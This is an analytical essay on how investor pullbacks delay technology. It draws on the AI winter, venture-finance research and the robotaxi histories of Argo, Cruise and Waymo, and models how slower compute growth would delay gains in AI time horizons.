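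Prestige took longer to recover. Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy, a pioneer of speech recognition, shared the Turing Award for 1994, and Pearl was the next to win it for AI, in 2011. Attendance at AI conferences returned to its old level only in the early 2010s. Senator, by contrast, dates the end of the winter to the mid-1990s. Forecasters will therefore reach very different estimates of how long a funding bust lasts depending on whether they look at prizes, conferences or budgets.

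### How much progress did the bust delay?

The first argument for a long delay is that neural networks were neglected. Backpropagation was available in 1986, and banks were using neural networks to read cheques ten years later, but the technique stayed marginal until the 2010s. In 2009 Hinton and two students spent a summer at Microsoft applying neural networks to speech transcription. Within months, according to the journalist Cade Metz, whom Haigh quotes, they matched a system that the company had worked on for more than a decade. Perhaps a better-funded field would have tried this sooner.

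But backpropagation needed a lot of computing power and training data, which were both scarce in the 1990s. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that revived investor interest in 2012, ran on graphics processors, a cheap source of computing power. More research money could have made up for some of the shortage. If the price of computing halved every two years, a laboratory with ten times its rivals' budget could have bought as much computing in 1995 as they could afford six to seven years later. That would have been a substantial head start, but much shorter than the 26 years between backpropagation and AlexNet.

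If the boom had continued, sponsors would probably have spent most of the money on expert systems, because those were what companies sold and textbooks taught. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed, in two sentences, learning programs that start from a random network. The bust may have helped neural networks by discrediting expert systems, their main rival.

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme funded faster computers, better chips and AI software together, but still missed its main military goals. The review *ARPA and SCI* suggests that many of these goals may have been out of reach at the time, however much DARPA spent. If so, the later cuts did not delay those goals by much. But speech recognition made steady progress under the same programme, so cuts there could have done more harm.

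Better evidence would separate the effect of money from the effects of hardware, data and ideas. Historians could look for neural network proposals that agencies rejected after 1987 and check whether the applicants left the field. They could also compare countries. South Korea's AI funding kept rising during the winter, but the groups that led the neural network revival were in Toronto, New York, Montreal and Lugano. This is weak evidence that money was not the main constraint, though Korean researchers may have worked on other kinds of AI.

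The most direct test would be to work out what it would have cost to train a system like AlexNet in 1995, 2000 and 2005. If a well-funded laboratory could have paid for the training and collected enough labelled images in 2000, then lack of support may have delayed the field by up to a decade. If the computing alone would have cost more than any laboratory's budget, even at the height of the boom, then most of the wait was for cheaper hardware.

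## How can investors' impatience stall a technology that works?

It is hard to know how much extra money would have helped the neural networks of the 1990s, because they also lacked cheap hardware. The effect of funding is easier to see in a project that would succeed if somebody paid for all of it. Investors usually pay for such a project in instalments, and it fails if a later instalment doesn't come. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017), in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, define financing risk as the risk that investors will not fund a project's next stage even though its value, if fully funded, has not changed.

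### Staged finance

Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, rarely give a company all the money it needs up front. They fund a period of work, then use the results to decide whether to continue. A biotech company might get enough money to test a compound in mice, and money for tests in primates only if the mice do well. This limits the investors' losses, which matters because around half of the start-ups they back end up worth nothing.

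The drawback of raising money in rounds is that the company has to keep finding willing investors. Early investors often specialise in young companies and count on others to pay for later rounds. They therefore have to guess how later investors will feel in a year or two, and if they expect pessimism, they may turn down a project they believe in.

If today's round is a good bet by itself, an investor should take it whatever happens next year. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf show that the fear of a bust can stop a rational investor only if it lowers the payoff from today's round. They argue that it does so because a start-up that can't raise more money has to accept a low offer from a buyer.

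The illustrative values in their model show how large the effect can be. Each round costs 100 and has a 50% chance of ending in a sale, a 20% chance of failure and a 30% chance of leaving the company needing another round. A buyer pays 300 if the company could raise more money elsewhere and 100 if it couldn't. The market has an 80% chance of staying as it is each period, and investors want a 10% return. If funding were certain, the project would be worth 50 more than it cost. In a good market that might turn bad, it is worth only 23 more. In a bad market it is worth 35 less than it costs, so nobody funds it. The technical odds are the same in all three cases. Investors' pessimism is also self-fulfilling, because each investor is right to refuse as long as the others will.

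A richer investor doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an investor has enough money for two rounds and the market turns bad after the first. That investor, like any other, would now expect to lose money on the second round, and the money already spent is gone either way. In the model, the only investors who avoid this problem are those who could fund the project forever from the returns on their capital. At a 10% return, a project that costs $5 million a year needs a backer willing to dedicate $50 million to it.

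A binding promise to pay for later rounds would work better, because it would reassure buyers. But the contract would have to release the investor if the technology failed but not if the market failed, and a court can't easily tell which has happened. Without such a clause, founders with three years of money will probably spend it all, even if the first year's results are hopeless. The promise therefore costs most where early failure is most likely, usually with the newest ideas. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare a coal power plant, whose backers can commit all the money at the start, with a new kind of biofuel refinery, which needs pilot tests and a demonstration plant first and has to raise money at each step. Robotaxi companies are in a similar position because they need years of road tests before they can collect fares.

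### What a forecaster can miss

Consider a project that needs three yearly rounds of funding and has a 50% chance of technical success if it gets them all. It already has the first. If investors refuse each later round 5% of the time, its overall chance of success is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 45%

If they refuse each later round 30% of the time, it is

0.70 × 0.70 × 0.5 ≈ 25%

A forecaster who looks only at the technology would say 50% in both cases. That is nearly right when money is easy to find, but about double the true chance when it isn't. Funding refusals lower the chance of success more for longer projects. With five later rounds instead of two, and a 30% chance of refusal at each, it drops to about 8%.

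People can also easily misjudge the technology afterwards. Out of 100 such projects in the bad market, about 25 succeed, 50 would have failed anyway, and the other 25 would have worked but ran out of money. Anyone who just counted the successes would conclude that the technology works one time in four, when it works one time in two. Funders who reasoned this way would cut back further.

In practice, unlike in the example, a refusal is not always final. The company may shrink and wait for a better market, or sell its technology to a larger firm, and the technology then arrives late.

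Most AI forecasts are also about whether anybody will build a system, not whether one particular company will. Suppose five companies pursue the same idea, and investors refuse 30% of requests in each round. If investors judge each company separately, the chance that at least one gets both later rounds is about 97%. But investors may follow one another, as AI's public sponsors did in the 1960s and 1970s. If all five companies always get the same answer, the chance falls to 49%.

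### Fund lives, debt and nervous customers

Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2021), in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, explain that a typical venture capital fund lasts ten years. Its managers invest the money in the first few years, and successful companies usually take another seven to ten years to be sold or listed on a stock market. If a fund backs a company in its third year and the technology needs twelve years, the fund is due to close before the technology is ready. Its managers must either find another owner for the fund's shares or avoid such projects.

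A bad year on the stock market can affect even a ten-year venture fund, partly because most of the fund's money comes from pension funds, university endowments and similar institutions, which aim to keep a fixed share of their assets in venture capital. Suppose a pension fund has $100 billion and holds its target of 15%, or $15 billion, in venture capital. If its other investments lose 30%, they fall from $85 billion to $59.5 billion. The venture holdings rarely change hands, so their value in the accounts may stay at $15 billion, which is now about 20% of the total. To get back to 15%, the pension fund commits less to new venture funds, even though nothing has changed at the start-ups.

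Losses in one field can also spread to another through a shared investor. A biotech firm, for example, could lose its backers because of their losses on internet companies. Townsend (2015), in *Propagation of Financial Shocks*, studied companies outside information technology after the internet bubble burst. Their chance of raising more money fell further if their investors also held internet companies. Weaker companies might have had worse investors, so Townsend also compared different investors in the same company. Investors with more internet holdings were less likely to join the company's next funding round.

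Debt makes the timetable stricter, because lenders expect payment whether or not the product is ready. A company that borrows $1 billion at 8% owes $80 million a year in interest. If it has no revenue for three years, it must find $240 million before its first sale. If the loan comes due before the project has earned enough to repay it, the company needs a new loan at a time it didn't choose. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare financing risk to this "rollover risk". A default doesn't always stop the technology, because a new owner can buy a finished factory cheaply and run it. The same could happen to data centres that companies built with borrowed money in 2026, but a half-finished research project is much harder to sell.

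Company managers can be impatient too. Research spending lowers this year's profit, and the benefits may arrive after the manager who approved it has left. Cancelling a project that is years from market is therefore a quick way to meet a profit target. But a recession also gives managers a reason to do more research, because moving engineers off current products loses fewer sales when sales are already poor. *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) cites one study in which public companies moved towards exploratory research in recessions, and another in which consumer goods firms short of finance launched fewer novel products. Managers' impatience is a plausible cause of delay, but forecasters can't assume it in every downturn.

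Customers can make a funding problem worse. A business that builds its operations around a new product needs the supplier to maintain it for years, as the customers of expert-system vendors did in the 1980s. If buyers doubt that the supplier will survive, they wait. Lower sales make the supplier more dependent on investors, who see the weak sales and become more cautious. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf mention that expected funding trouble can also reduce a company's value today by leading customers to delay purchases and nervous employees to look for other jobs.

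### What happens to start-ups in booms and busts

The best evidence on these mechanisms comes from American start-ups. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 start-ups that received their first early-stage investment between 1985 and 2004, and recorded their outcomes as of the end of 2010. They divided the 80 quarters into a more active half and a less active half, based on how many start-ups received their first funding in each quarter.

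| | First funded in an active quarter | First funded in a less active quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the three years after first funding, among those that went public | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years, among those that went public | 8.4 | 5.5 |

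Start-ups funded in active quarters failed more often, but the ones that succeeded were worth more and had more influential patents. Investor carelessness alone should have made the successes worse too. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors back riskier and more original companies when they expect money to remain plentiful. The pattern also held when they compared each investor's choices in active and quiet periods, so it wasn't due only to different investors entering the market during booms.

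Some of these companies may have failed because of financing risk rather than because their ideas were bolder, since a start-up that raised its first money in 1999 probably needed more after the crash. When the bubble years of 1998 to 2000 were excluded, the link between active markets and failure shrank by more than half, though it remained statistically significant. The link between active markets and the value of successful companies hardly changed. The crash therefore probably explains many of the failures, but not the larger successes.

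Another difficulty is that good ideas attract money, so a boom might coincide with original companies without causing investors to choose them. To address this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at money that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies, but pension funds tend to put them in the same category as venture capital. When more money goes into that category, venture capitalists get some of it even if start-ups have no better ideas than before. Using only this part of the variation in funding, they found a stronger version of the same pattern. A strong economy could still help both buyout funds and start-ups, but the result suggests that money itself changes what investors are willing to try.

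Howell and colleagues matched venture capital records to 2.68 million patents granted to American firms between 1976 and 2017, and compared patents that firms had applied for in recessions with those from normal times. They measured a patent's importance mainly by how often later patents cited it.

In normal times, a patent from a venture-backed start-up was about 2.5 times as likely as other patents to be among the most-cited 1%, but in recessions it was only twice as likely. The whole decline came from early-stage companies, whose patents went from roughly three times as likely to twice as likely.

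In recessions, the number of early-stage deals fell by about 30% and the money invested in them by 39%, while late-stage deals showed no clear change. Investors also turned towards companies they had already backed. The share of deals led by an existing investor rose by 3.4 percentage points, about 15% above its usual level.

When a recession began, the quality of patents fell because different companies were producing them, not because existing companies became less inventive. Howell and colleagues attribute this change mainly to investors choosing safer start-ups. Start-ups that had raised money in the six months before a recession showed no relative decline, presumably because they didn't need to raise more until later. This supports the explanation, but investors also choose more original companies in booms, so these start-ups may have been unusually inventive from the beginning.

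A recession might instead have reduced the opportunities for new technology. In that case, deals should have fallen most in the industries that recessions hit hardest, but the decline was similar across most industries. The Covid-19 recession was a useful test because it started suddenly. The number of early-stage deals per week was 34% lower in the four months after March 4, 2020 than in the five months before. The drop in each sector had no meaningful relationship to the fall in that sector's share prices. It is unlikely that a third of the good opportunities vanished within weeks, although lockdowns also made it harder to meet new founders, which may explain part of the drop.

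Patents are an imperfect measure for AI, where researchers publish many important ideas as papers or code. The studies also don't show how many years any technology lost. If start-ups are less original during a recession, the neglected ideas could be delayed for a long time, or only briefly if investors fund them as soon as the market recovers.

### Are busts healthy?

Some economists expect busts to help innovation. The argument goes back to Joseph Schumpeter, who thought recessions clear away weak businesses and make room for better ones. Workers and equipment leave failing projects, and investors ask harder questions before they invest.

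Parts of this argument are right. Economists who studied 46 new products, from cars and lasers to penicillin, repeatedly found a rush of new companies followed by a shakeout. As Janeway and colleagues point out, these products reached the market well before a formal venture capital industry existed. Companies tried different versions, customers settled on one, and most of the other producers closed. A fall in the number of AI companies could have the same cause.

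Booms can also waste money. Gompers and Lerner, writing about the slump of 2000 and 2001, argue that overfunding fashionable sectors can make venture capital much less effective. They accept that a long downturn may eventually leave good companies without money, but consider many of the "dire predictions" overstated. In earlier work on more than 4,000 ventures, they found that doubling the money committed to venture funds raised start-up valuations by 7% to 20%. Some of the extra money in a boom therefore goes into higher prices for the same companies, and losing that money does little harm to research.

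The claim about talent also has some support. Howell and colleagues cite evidence that employees leave distressed firms to start new ones. But these founders need early-stage investors, who pull back more than other investors in recessions. Engineers who can't fund a company may take jobs in another field.

The argument that busts remove mainly bad projects is weakest on the quality of the companies that survive. If it were right, the early-stage companies that still got money should have produced better patents than usual, but Howell and colleagues found that they produced less important ones. Investors became more selective, but they chose safer projects. That fits the lower failure rate of start-ups from quiet periods and explains why so many solid companies date from recessions. A breakthrough in AI is more likely to come from the risky projects that investors drop.

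Evidence from the Great Depression, a much deeper crisis, is mixed. *Crisis Innovation*, by Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, compared areas of the United States that suffered more and less during the Depression. Local distress caused a sudden and lasting fall in patents from independent technological entrepreneurs, who were then the largest source of inventions. The paper nevertheless concludes that innovation in a crisis can be more resilient than it looks.

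How much a bust harms sound projects probably depends largely on how long it lasts. Companies that have recently raised money can get through a bad year without raising more, and a short bust after a wasteful boom may remove more bad projects than good ones. After two or three years, even well-run companies need new money, and the harm grows.

### Companies that fund themselves

These findings don't directly apply to the largest technology companies, which can pay for AI with profits from other businesses. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf predict that innovation will be much steadier inside such firms than at start-ups, but they leave this for others to test. Under their rule, a company that spent $500 million a year on training AI systems would need about $5 billion of assets earning 10% to be safe from financing risk, a modest sum for a company with a large, profitable business. The threshold rises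 with the project's cost, so a company spending $50 billion a year would need $500 billion of such assets, which few companies have.

Executives at a profitable company can still lose patience and cancel a project that works, for much the same reasons as a venture capitalist. They review the budget every year, and shareholders may object if spending rises faster than revenue. But unlike a venture capitalist, they don't have to guess what an unknown investor will do next year, and they can keep a small team going at little cost until conditions improve.

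The effect of a recession is harder to predict for AI developers that spend more than they earn. They are large and have existing customers, like the late-stage companies that came through past recessions with little damage. But they still have to return to investors, as young start-ups do, and they need far more money each time. Few investors can provide that much, so two or three refusals could hurt them as much as the retreat of an entire market hurts a small company. The start-up studies contain almost no companies of this kind. A forecaster who applied the 30% fall in early-stage deals to them would probably overstate the danger in an ordinary recession, but relying on the steady record of late-stage deals might lead the forecaster to underestimate the danger if investors turned against AI itself.

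## What happened when investors lost patience with self-driving cars?

Venture investment in self-driving cars fell by more than half after 2021, yet by late 2026 people in 15 American cities could hail a car with no driver. Technical progress therefore did not track investment. Three companies with wealthy owners also fared differently. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in 2022, and General Motors gave up on Cruise's driverless taxis in 2024. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009 and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, kept its funding and expanded.

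### Promises and missed dates

Carmakers and technology companies began to announce dates for large-scale service in the mid-2010s.

| Announced | Company | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Ford | Fully autonomous cars in a ride-hailing service in 2021 | At the end of 2021 the cars still carried safety drivers |
| November 2017 | GM | Robotaxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022, in San Francisco |
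| March 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 electric Jaguars for its service by about 2022 | Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 |
| April 2019 | Tesla | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla's first robotaxi passengers rode in 2025, with an employee on board |

Ford, GM and Tesla had all missed their target dates for self-driving cars by the end of 2021, the peak year for investment in the field, so a shortage of money can't explain those delays. Waymo is also late, even though it never lost its main backer. It now plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), about five years later than it first hoped.

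The technology wasn't ready. A car that can handle ordinary traffic makes for an impressive demonstration, but a driverless taxi also has to handle roadworks, ambulances, and people who step out from behind parked vans. Each of these events is rare, but there are many kinds, so a system can look almost finished for years.

### How far investment fell

Estimates of the funding differ because analysts count different companies and regions. *State of Robotics* (2026), by the venture capital firm F-Prime, covers the Americas, Europe and Israel. An article on CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency data site, gives higher totals for venture funding up to 2023. For comparison, Reuters' *US startup funding drops 30% in 2023 despite AI frenzy* (2024) gives figures for all American start-ups.

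| Year | Self-driving (F-Prime) | Self-driving (CryptoRank) | All US start-ups (Reuters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $9.7 billion | $12.7 billion | $348 billion |
| 2022 | $4.1 billion | $5.9 billion | $242 billion |
| 2023 | $2.2 billion | $5.7 billion | $171 billion |
| 2024 | $8.4 billion | | |
| 2025 | $0.9 billion or $1.3 billion | | |
| Early 2026 | $16 billion | | |

(F-Prime gives two different totals for 2025.)

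Funding for self-driving companies fell from its 2021 peak by 77% in F-Prime's figures and 55% in CryptoRank's by 2023. Funding for all American start-ups fell 51% over the same two years as interest rates rose, so much of the decline was not specific to self-driving cars. But funding for self-driving companies fell sooner, dropping by more than half in 2022 alone, when funding for start-ups in general fell about 30%.

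The consultancy Oliver Wyman found a milder decline in 2023, from $9.2 billion to $7 billion. It blamed safety concerns and the economy, but also noted that the biggest American companies had raised a lot in 2022, so some of them probably had less need to raise more. These figures are a poor guide to what Ford, GM and Alphabet spent from their own budgets, which probably changed less from year to year.

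### Did self-driving cars have a winter?

In March 2023, a writer on an online forum argued that investors had not lost patience with self-driving cars. The writer accepted that public interest had declined, but cited a steady rise in patents and more than $12 billion of investment in 2021, well above the average for the previous decade. The writer also put the chance of a general AI winter by 2030 at only 5%, and suggested that if AI systems disappointed people, investment might level off, as it seemed to have done for self-driving cars, rather than collapse.

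That judgement was already out of date. The writer's latest annual figure was for the peak year, and funding had since fallen by more than half. The post counted a fall of at least 50% in annual investment as a winter, so the field had just had one by that definition. The writer admitted to not having found great data. Annual totals appear late, so anyone who relies on them can miss the first year of a bust.

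The total depends so heavily on Waymo that it is harder to say whether the fall lasted. Waymo raised $2.5 billion in 2021 and $5.6 billion in 2024. Without Waymo, F-Prime's total was about $7.2 billion in 2021, $2.2 billion in 2023, $2.8 billion in 2024 and at most $1.3 billion in 2025. F-Prime leaves Cruise out of its 2024 figure, which makes that year look somewhat worse than it was. Even so, funding for the other Western companies stayed low for four years, while funding for the whole field recovered sharply in the third.

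The same problem affects the record figures for 2026. Vidal and Gupta (2026), writing for S&P Global, report that private equity investment in autonomous vehicles reached $23.3 billion in the first four months, the highest in at least ten years. The number of deals, however, was roughly on pace with 2025. American companies received $18.3 billion of the money, including $16 billion for Waymo and $1.75 billion for Saronic, which makes crewless boats. That leaves about $500 million for all other American companies in the category combined. Companies outside the United States raised about $5 billion.

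Most of Waymo's Western rivals went through a winter, but Waymo did not. Forecasters needed to watch Waymo to judge whether robotaxis would arrive at all, and its rivals to judge how many companies would offer them.

### Argo AI

Two engineers who had worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber founded Argo in late 2016. It raised about $3.6 billion, mostly from Ford and Volkswagen. In May 2022 it began running cars without drivers in Miami and Austin, with only employees as passengers. Five months later both owners stopped funding it, and Argo closed.

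Ford gave several reasons for its decision. It said that large-scale commercialisation "will be further out than originally anticipated" (MarketBeat, 2022). It moved money to driver-assistance features, which customers were keen on and which it could sell much sooner. It also said Argo had failed to attract other investors. Ford reduced the value of its stake by $2.7 billion and reported a loss for the quarter. Lienert and White (2022) add that carmakers were under pressure from the rising cost of electric vehicles. GM was under the same pressure but chose to spend more on Cruise, so Ford's decision wasn't forced.

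Losing its funding clearly ended Argo as a company. It is much more doubtful that this stopped a technology that was about to work, since Ford left partly because a large business still seemed far off.

Argo was also unlucky in its timing. Eighteen months before it closed, it was considering a stock market listing, according to Fortune (2022). Its rival Aurora listed in November 2021. Aurora's shares lost about 80% of their value in 2022, but the company still had the cash it had raised, and in 2025 it began running driverless trucks commercially in Texas. Argo might also have survived if it had listed in 2021. Motorway trucking is a different problem from city taxis, so Aurora's success doesn't prove that Argo would have had a working product. The case that money was decisive for Argo is moderately good, and it rests mostly on this comparison.

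### Cruise

GM bought Cruise in 2016. By 2021 investors valued Cruise at more than $30 billion, and at its height it ran robotaxis in San Francisco, Austin, Houston and Phoenix. *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024) puts GM's total funding at more than $10 billion. *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* (Silicon UK) puts GM's own investment at $2.4 billion, but describes a project of similar scale. Cruise had operating losses of more than $10 billion from 2016 and less than $500 million in revenue.

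In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. The company later agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the crash (AP, *GM to retreat from robotaxis*, 2024).

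GM kept funding Cruise's robotaxi programme for another 14 months. When it ended the programme in December 2024, it cited the "considerable time and resources that would be needed to scale the business" and growing competition. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*.

The case that money was decisive is weaker for Cruise than for Argo. Cruise had lost its permits and much of the public's trust, and it had fallen behind Waymo. These setbacks made the company less valuable, so this wasn't financing risk in the strict sense. Investors were also still funding the field. Less than two months before GM's announcement, Google led a $5.6 billion investment that valued Waymo at $45 billion, according to Global Venturing.

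GM's money still mattered, though more narrowly, because more funding would have given Cruise a second chance. Cruise had returned to the road with safety drivers during 2024 and had already shown that it could carry paying passengers without them. Nobody can say whether it would have used that chance well, but the accident, and what Cruise told regulators about it, came before GM stopped funding the company.

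The accident also helps to separate the effects of safety failures from those of regulation in general. Waymo operated in the same city under the same Californian regulators, who let it continue. The rules did slow both companies, since each needed permits for every stage from testing to paid rides.

### Waymo

Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, before investment began to fall. The slump still had some effect on the company, which in 2023 cut about 8% of its staff and put its trucking project aside to concentrate on taxis.

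*Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo went on to provide 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. In February 2026, it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, and it raised $16 billion. In September, *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) discussed an outside estimate that would put weekly rides at more than double the February rate. By the end of October, Waymo was operating in 15 American cities.

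All this is still very expensive. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $372 million. That quarterly loss was about twice what GM hoped to save in a year by leaving the business. Alphabet could afford it because the company as a whole still made an operating profit of $40.6 billion that quarter.

Even with this much money, Waymo has grown more slowly than it planned. In February it said the new funds would help it enter more than 20 new cities in 2026, including London and Tokyo. With two months of the year left, it had added about nine. Money can buy cars and depots fairly quickly, but Waymo still has to test in each new city and, in many places, wait for permission.

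### What one patient owner can do

The effect of the funding slump depends on which event a forecaster was predicting. The slump did not delay the first public driverless taxi service, which already existed. It may well have delayed the spread of robotaxis to many cities, because two companies that might have competed with Waymo were gone. The size of that delay is unknown, because if Cruise had survived, it might have opened in a dozen more cities by 2026, or had another serious accident and set back the whole industry.

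Alphabet's support kept self-driving technology going through several years when most investors had lost interest. Ordinary investors would have found it hard to wait that long. A lawyer told Vidal and Gupta that private equity firms want growth and a way to sell their stake within five to ten years, and have little patience for companies that might be 10 to 20 years from revenue. Alphabet's Waymo took almost ten years to charge its first fares and still loses money.

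Alphabet's patience may have helped Waymo succeed, but Alphabet may also have stayed because Waymo's cars were better than its rivals'. If Cruise had avoided its accident and Waymo had caused one, GM might now look like the patient owner. Comparing three companies can't settle which explanation is right, because the company with the most reliable funding also had the longest experience and probably the best technology.

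Nor does the case reveal how often a technology finds such an owner. Uber and Lyft also had self-driving projects and sold them in 2020 and 2021. Counting Ford and Volkswagen as one, that makes five large owners, of which only Alphabet kept going. Suppose each had a 20% chance of persisting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would persist is then

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

On those assumptions, the field had a one-in-three chance of losing all five. The technology might still have survived, since Baidu and Pony.ai were developing robotaxis in China, but American cities would probably have waited longer for them.

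Waymo now depends more on the patience of outside funders. In October 2026 it took on its first debt, borrowing $5 billion at a reported 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate (Dina, 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*). That margin alone costs about $260 million a year, which Waymo has to pay whether or not the new cities make money.

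## How much would a funding slowdown delay AI progress?

Nobody can say how long the slump in investment delayed robotaxis, because the field had only a few large companies and each had its own problems. General-purpose AI systems have progressed more smoothly. Their time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, and so has the compute behind them. If compute drives the time horizon, a forecaster can estimate how many years a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress.

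### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on each task several times and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The system's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is 50%.

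A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which the system usually finishes much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across such tasks, not the chance of success on each one. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

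The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

In the model that Whitfill and colleagues published in November 2025, the time horizon (Y) depends on training compute (C) multiplied by algorithm quality (A). Algorithms improve with experimental compute (E). The exponent λ determines how much extra experiments help, and β determines how quickly ideas become harder to find.

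Write g(X) for the growth rate of any quantity X, and suppose that a 1% rise in A × C lengthens the time horizon by γ%. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, so

g(Y) = γ × [g(C) + g(A)]

The growth rate of the algorithms depends on experimental compute and on how far they have already improved:

g(A) ∝ E^λ / A^β

This rate is steady only when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means that λ × g(E) = β × g(A). If algorithms are improving more slowly than that, experiments outpace the rising difficulty of new ideas and g(A) increases. If they are improving faster, g(A) falls. Either way it settles at

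g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

Now assume that training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, g. Then

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

If γ, λ and β are all constant, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which together imply that the time horizon should grow about 0.9 times as fast as compute. At OpenAI, the two grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025, a little over threefold a year.

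These are continuous growth rates, so if compute triples every year, halving its growth rate would make it grow about 1.7-fold a year and take two years to triple.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

The result depends on γ staying the same as systems grow. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues fitted lines with a single shared slope, γ, to 30 data points from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, using logarithmic scales and covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. The R² was 0.906, where 1 would mean that every model lay exactly on the line for its family and benchmark. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Llama's developers used the same body of text for every size, which left the biggest model short of data. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same training error,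 which raised the R² to 0.949.

Most of the time horizons in the test came from scores on other benchmarks, and the direct measurements of Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. More importantly, the test holds algorithms fixed, so the half of the model in which experimental compute drives algorithmic improvement remains an assumption. The model implies that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, close to an earlier independent estimate, but the 95% confidence interval is about twofold to 37-fold.

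### What OpenAI's own plans imply

To get dates from the model, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecasts of its computing costs up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that growth after 2030 would continue at the pace of the final forecast year. On that path, compute growth stays close to its previous rate until around 2028 and then slows.

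If compute had stayed on its old trend, AI systems would have reached a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2029, four years earlier than they would under OpenAI's compute plans. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

These delays don't come from a bust. Spending grows by a smaller percentage each year, and that alone costs four years.

The delays could also be longer. The flattening among the largest models may mean that γ falls as systems grow, so each further gain takes more compute than the last. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

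The paper's calendar dates are outdated because time horizons have grown much faster since it came out. If the November 2026 trend continues, the 50% horizon will reach one working month in about September 2027. The paper's method for calculating a delay can still be useful with newer figures.

### A worked example from November 2026

If a 27-hour horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a working month of about 167 hours after 2.6 doublings, or about 9.5 months. It reaches a working year of 2,000 hours after 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months. In the model, halving compute growth doubles the time per doubling to 7.2 months.

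| Time horizon | Growth continues | Growth halves now | Growth halves in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 9.5 months | 19 months | 9.5 months |
| 2,000 hours | 22 months | 45 months | 33 months |

A slowdown delays distant milestones more because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after it starts. If growth halves, the delay equals the time that would otherwise have remained when the slowdown began. A slowdown that starts in a year doesn't affect the 167-hour milestone, but it delays the 2,000-hour one by more than ten months. Requiring higher reliability also lengthens the delay. A system's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon must grow more to reach any given length, and more of that growth happens during the slowdown.

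The starting point is uncertain because it depends on estimates of how long people take on each task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would shift every date in the "growth continues" column by a little over four months. Halving growth matters more, since it delays even the nearer milestone by 9.5 months.

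The 2,000-hour row needs more caution. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending these trends much past one working month, because AI systems may by then be doing a large part of AI research and speeding it up.

### Slower growth and an actual fall

People often use "funding slowdown" to describe both flat spending and falling spending, but the two have very different effects on compute. Suppose a developer triples its compute in a year, from 33 units to 100, by buying 67 units, and that a dollar buys 40% more compute the following year. If the developer spends the same amount again, it adds about 93 units and ends with 193. If it halves its spending, it adds about 47 and ends with 147. Even with spending halved, its compute still grows, but at about a third of the previous year's rate on a logarithmic scale.

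A developer that rents its chips has no such protection. If it halves its budget, it can rent only 70 units in the second year, so its compute falls by 30%. A bust would therefore slow research sooner at AI companies that rely on cloud providers than at the cloud providers themselves.

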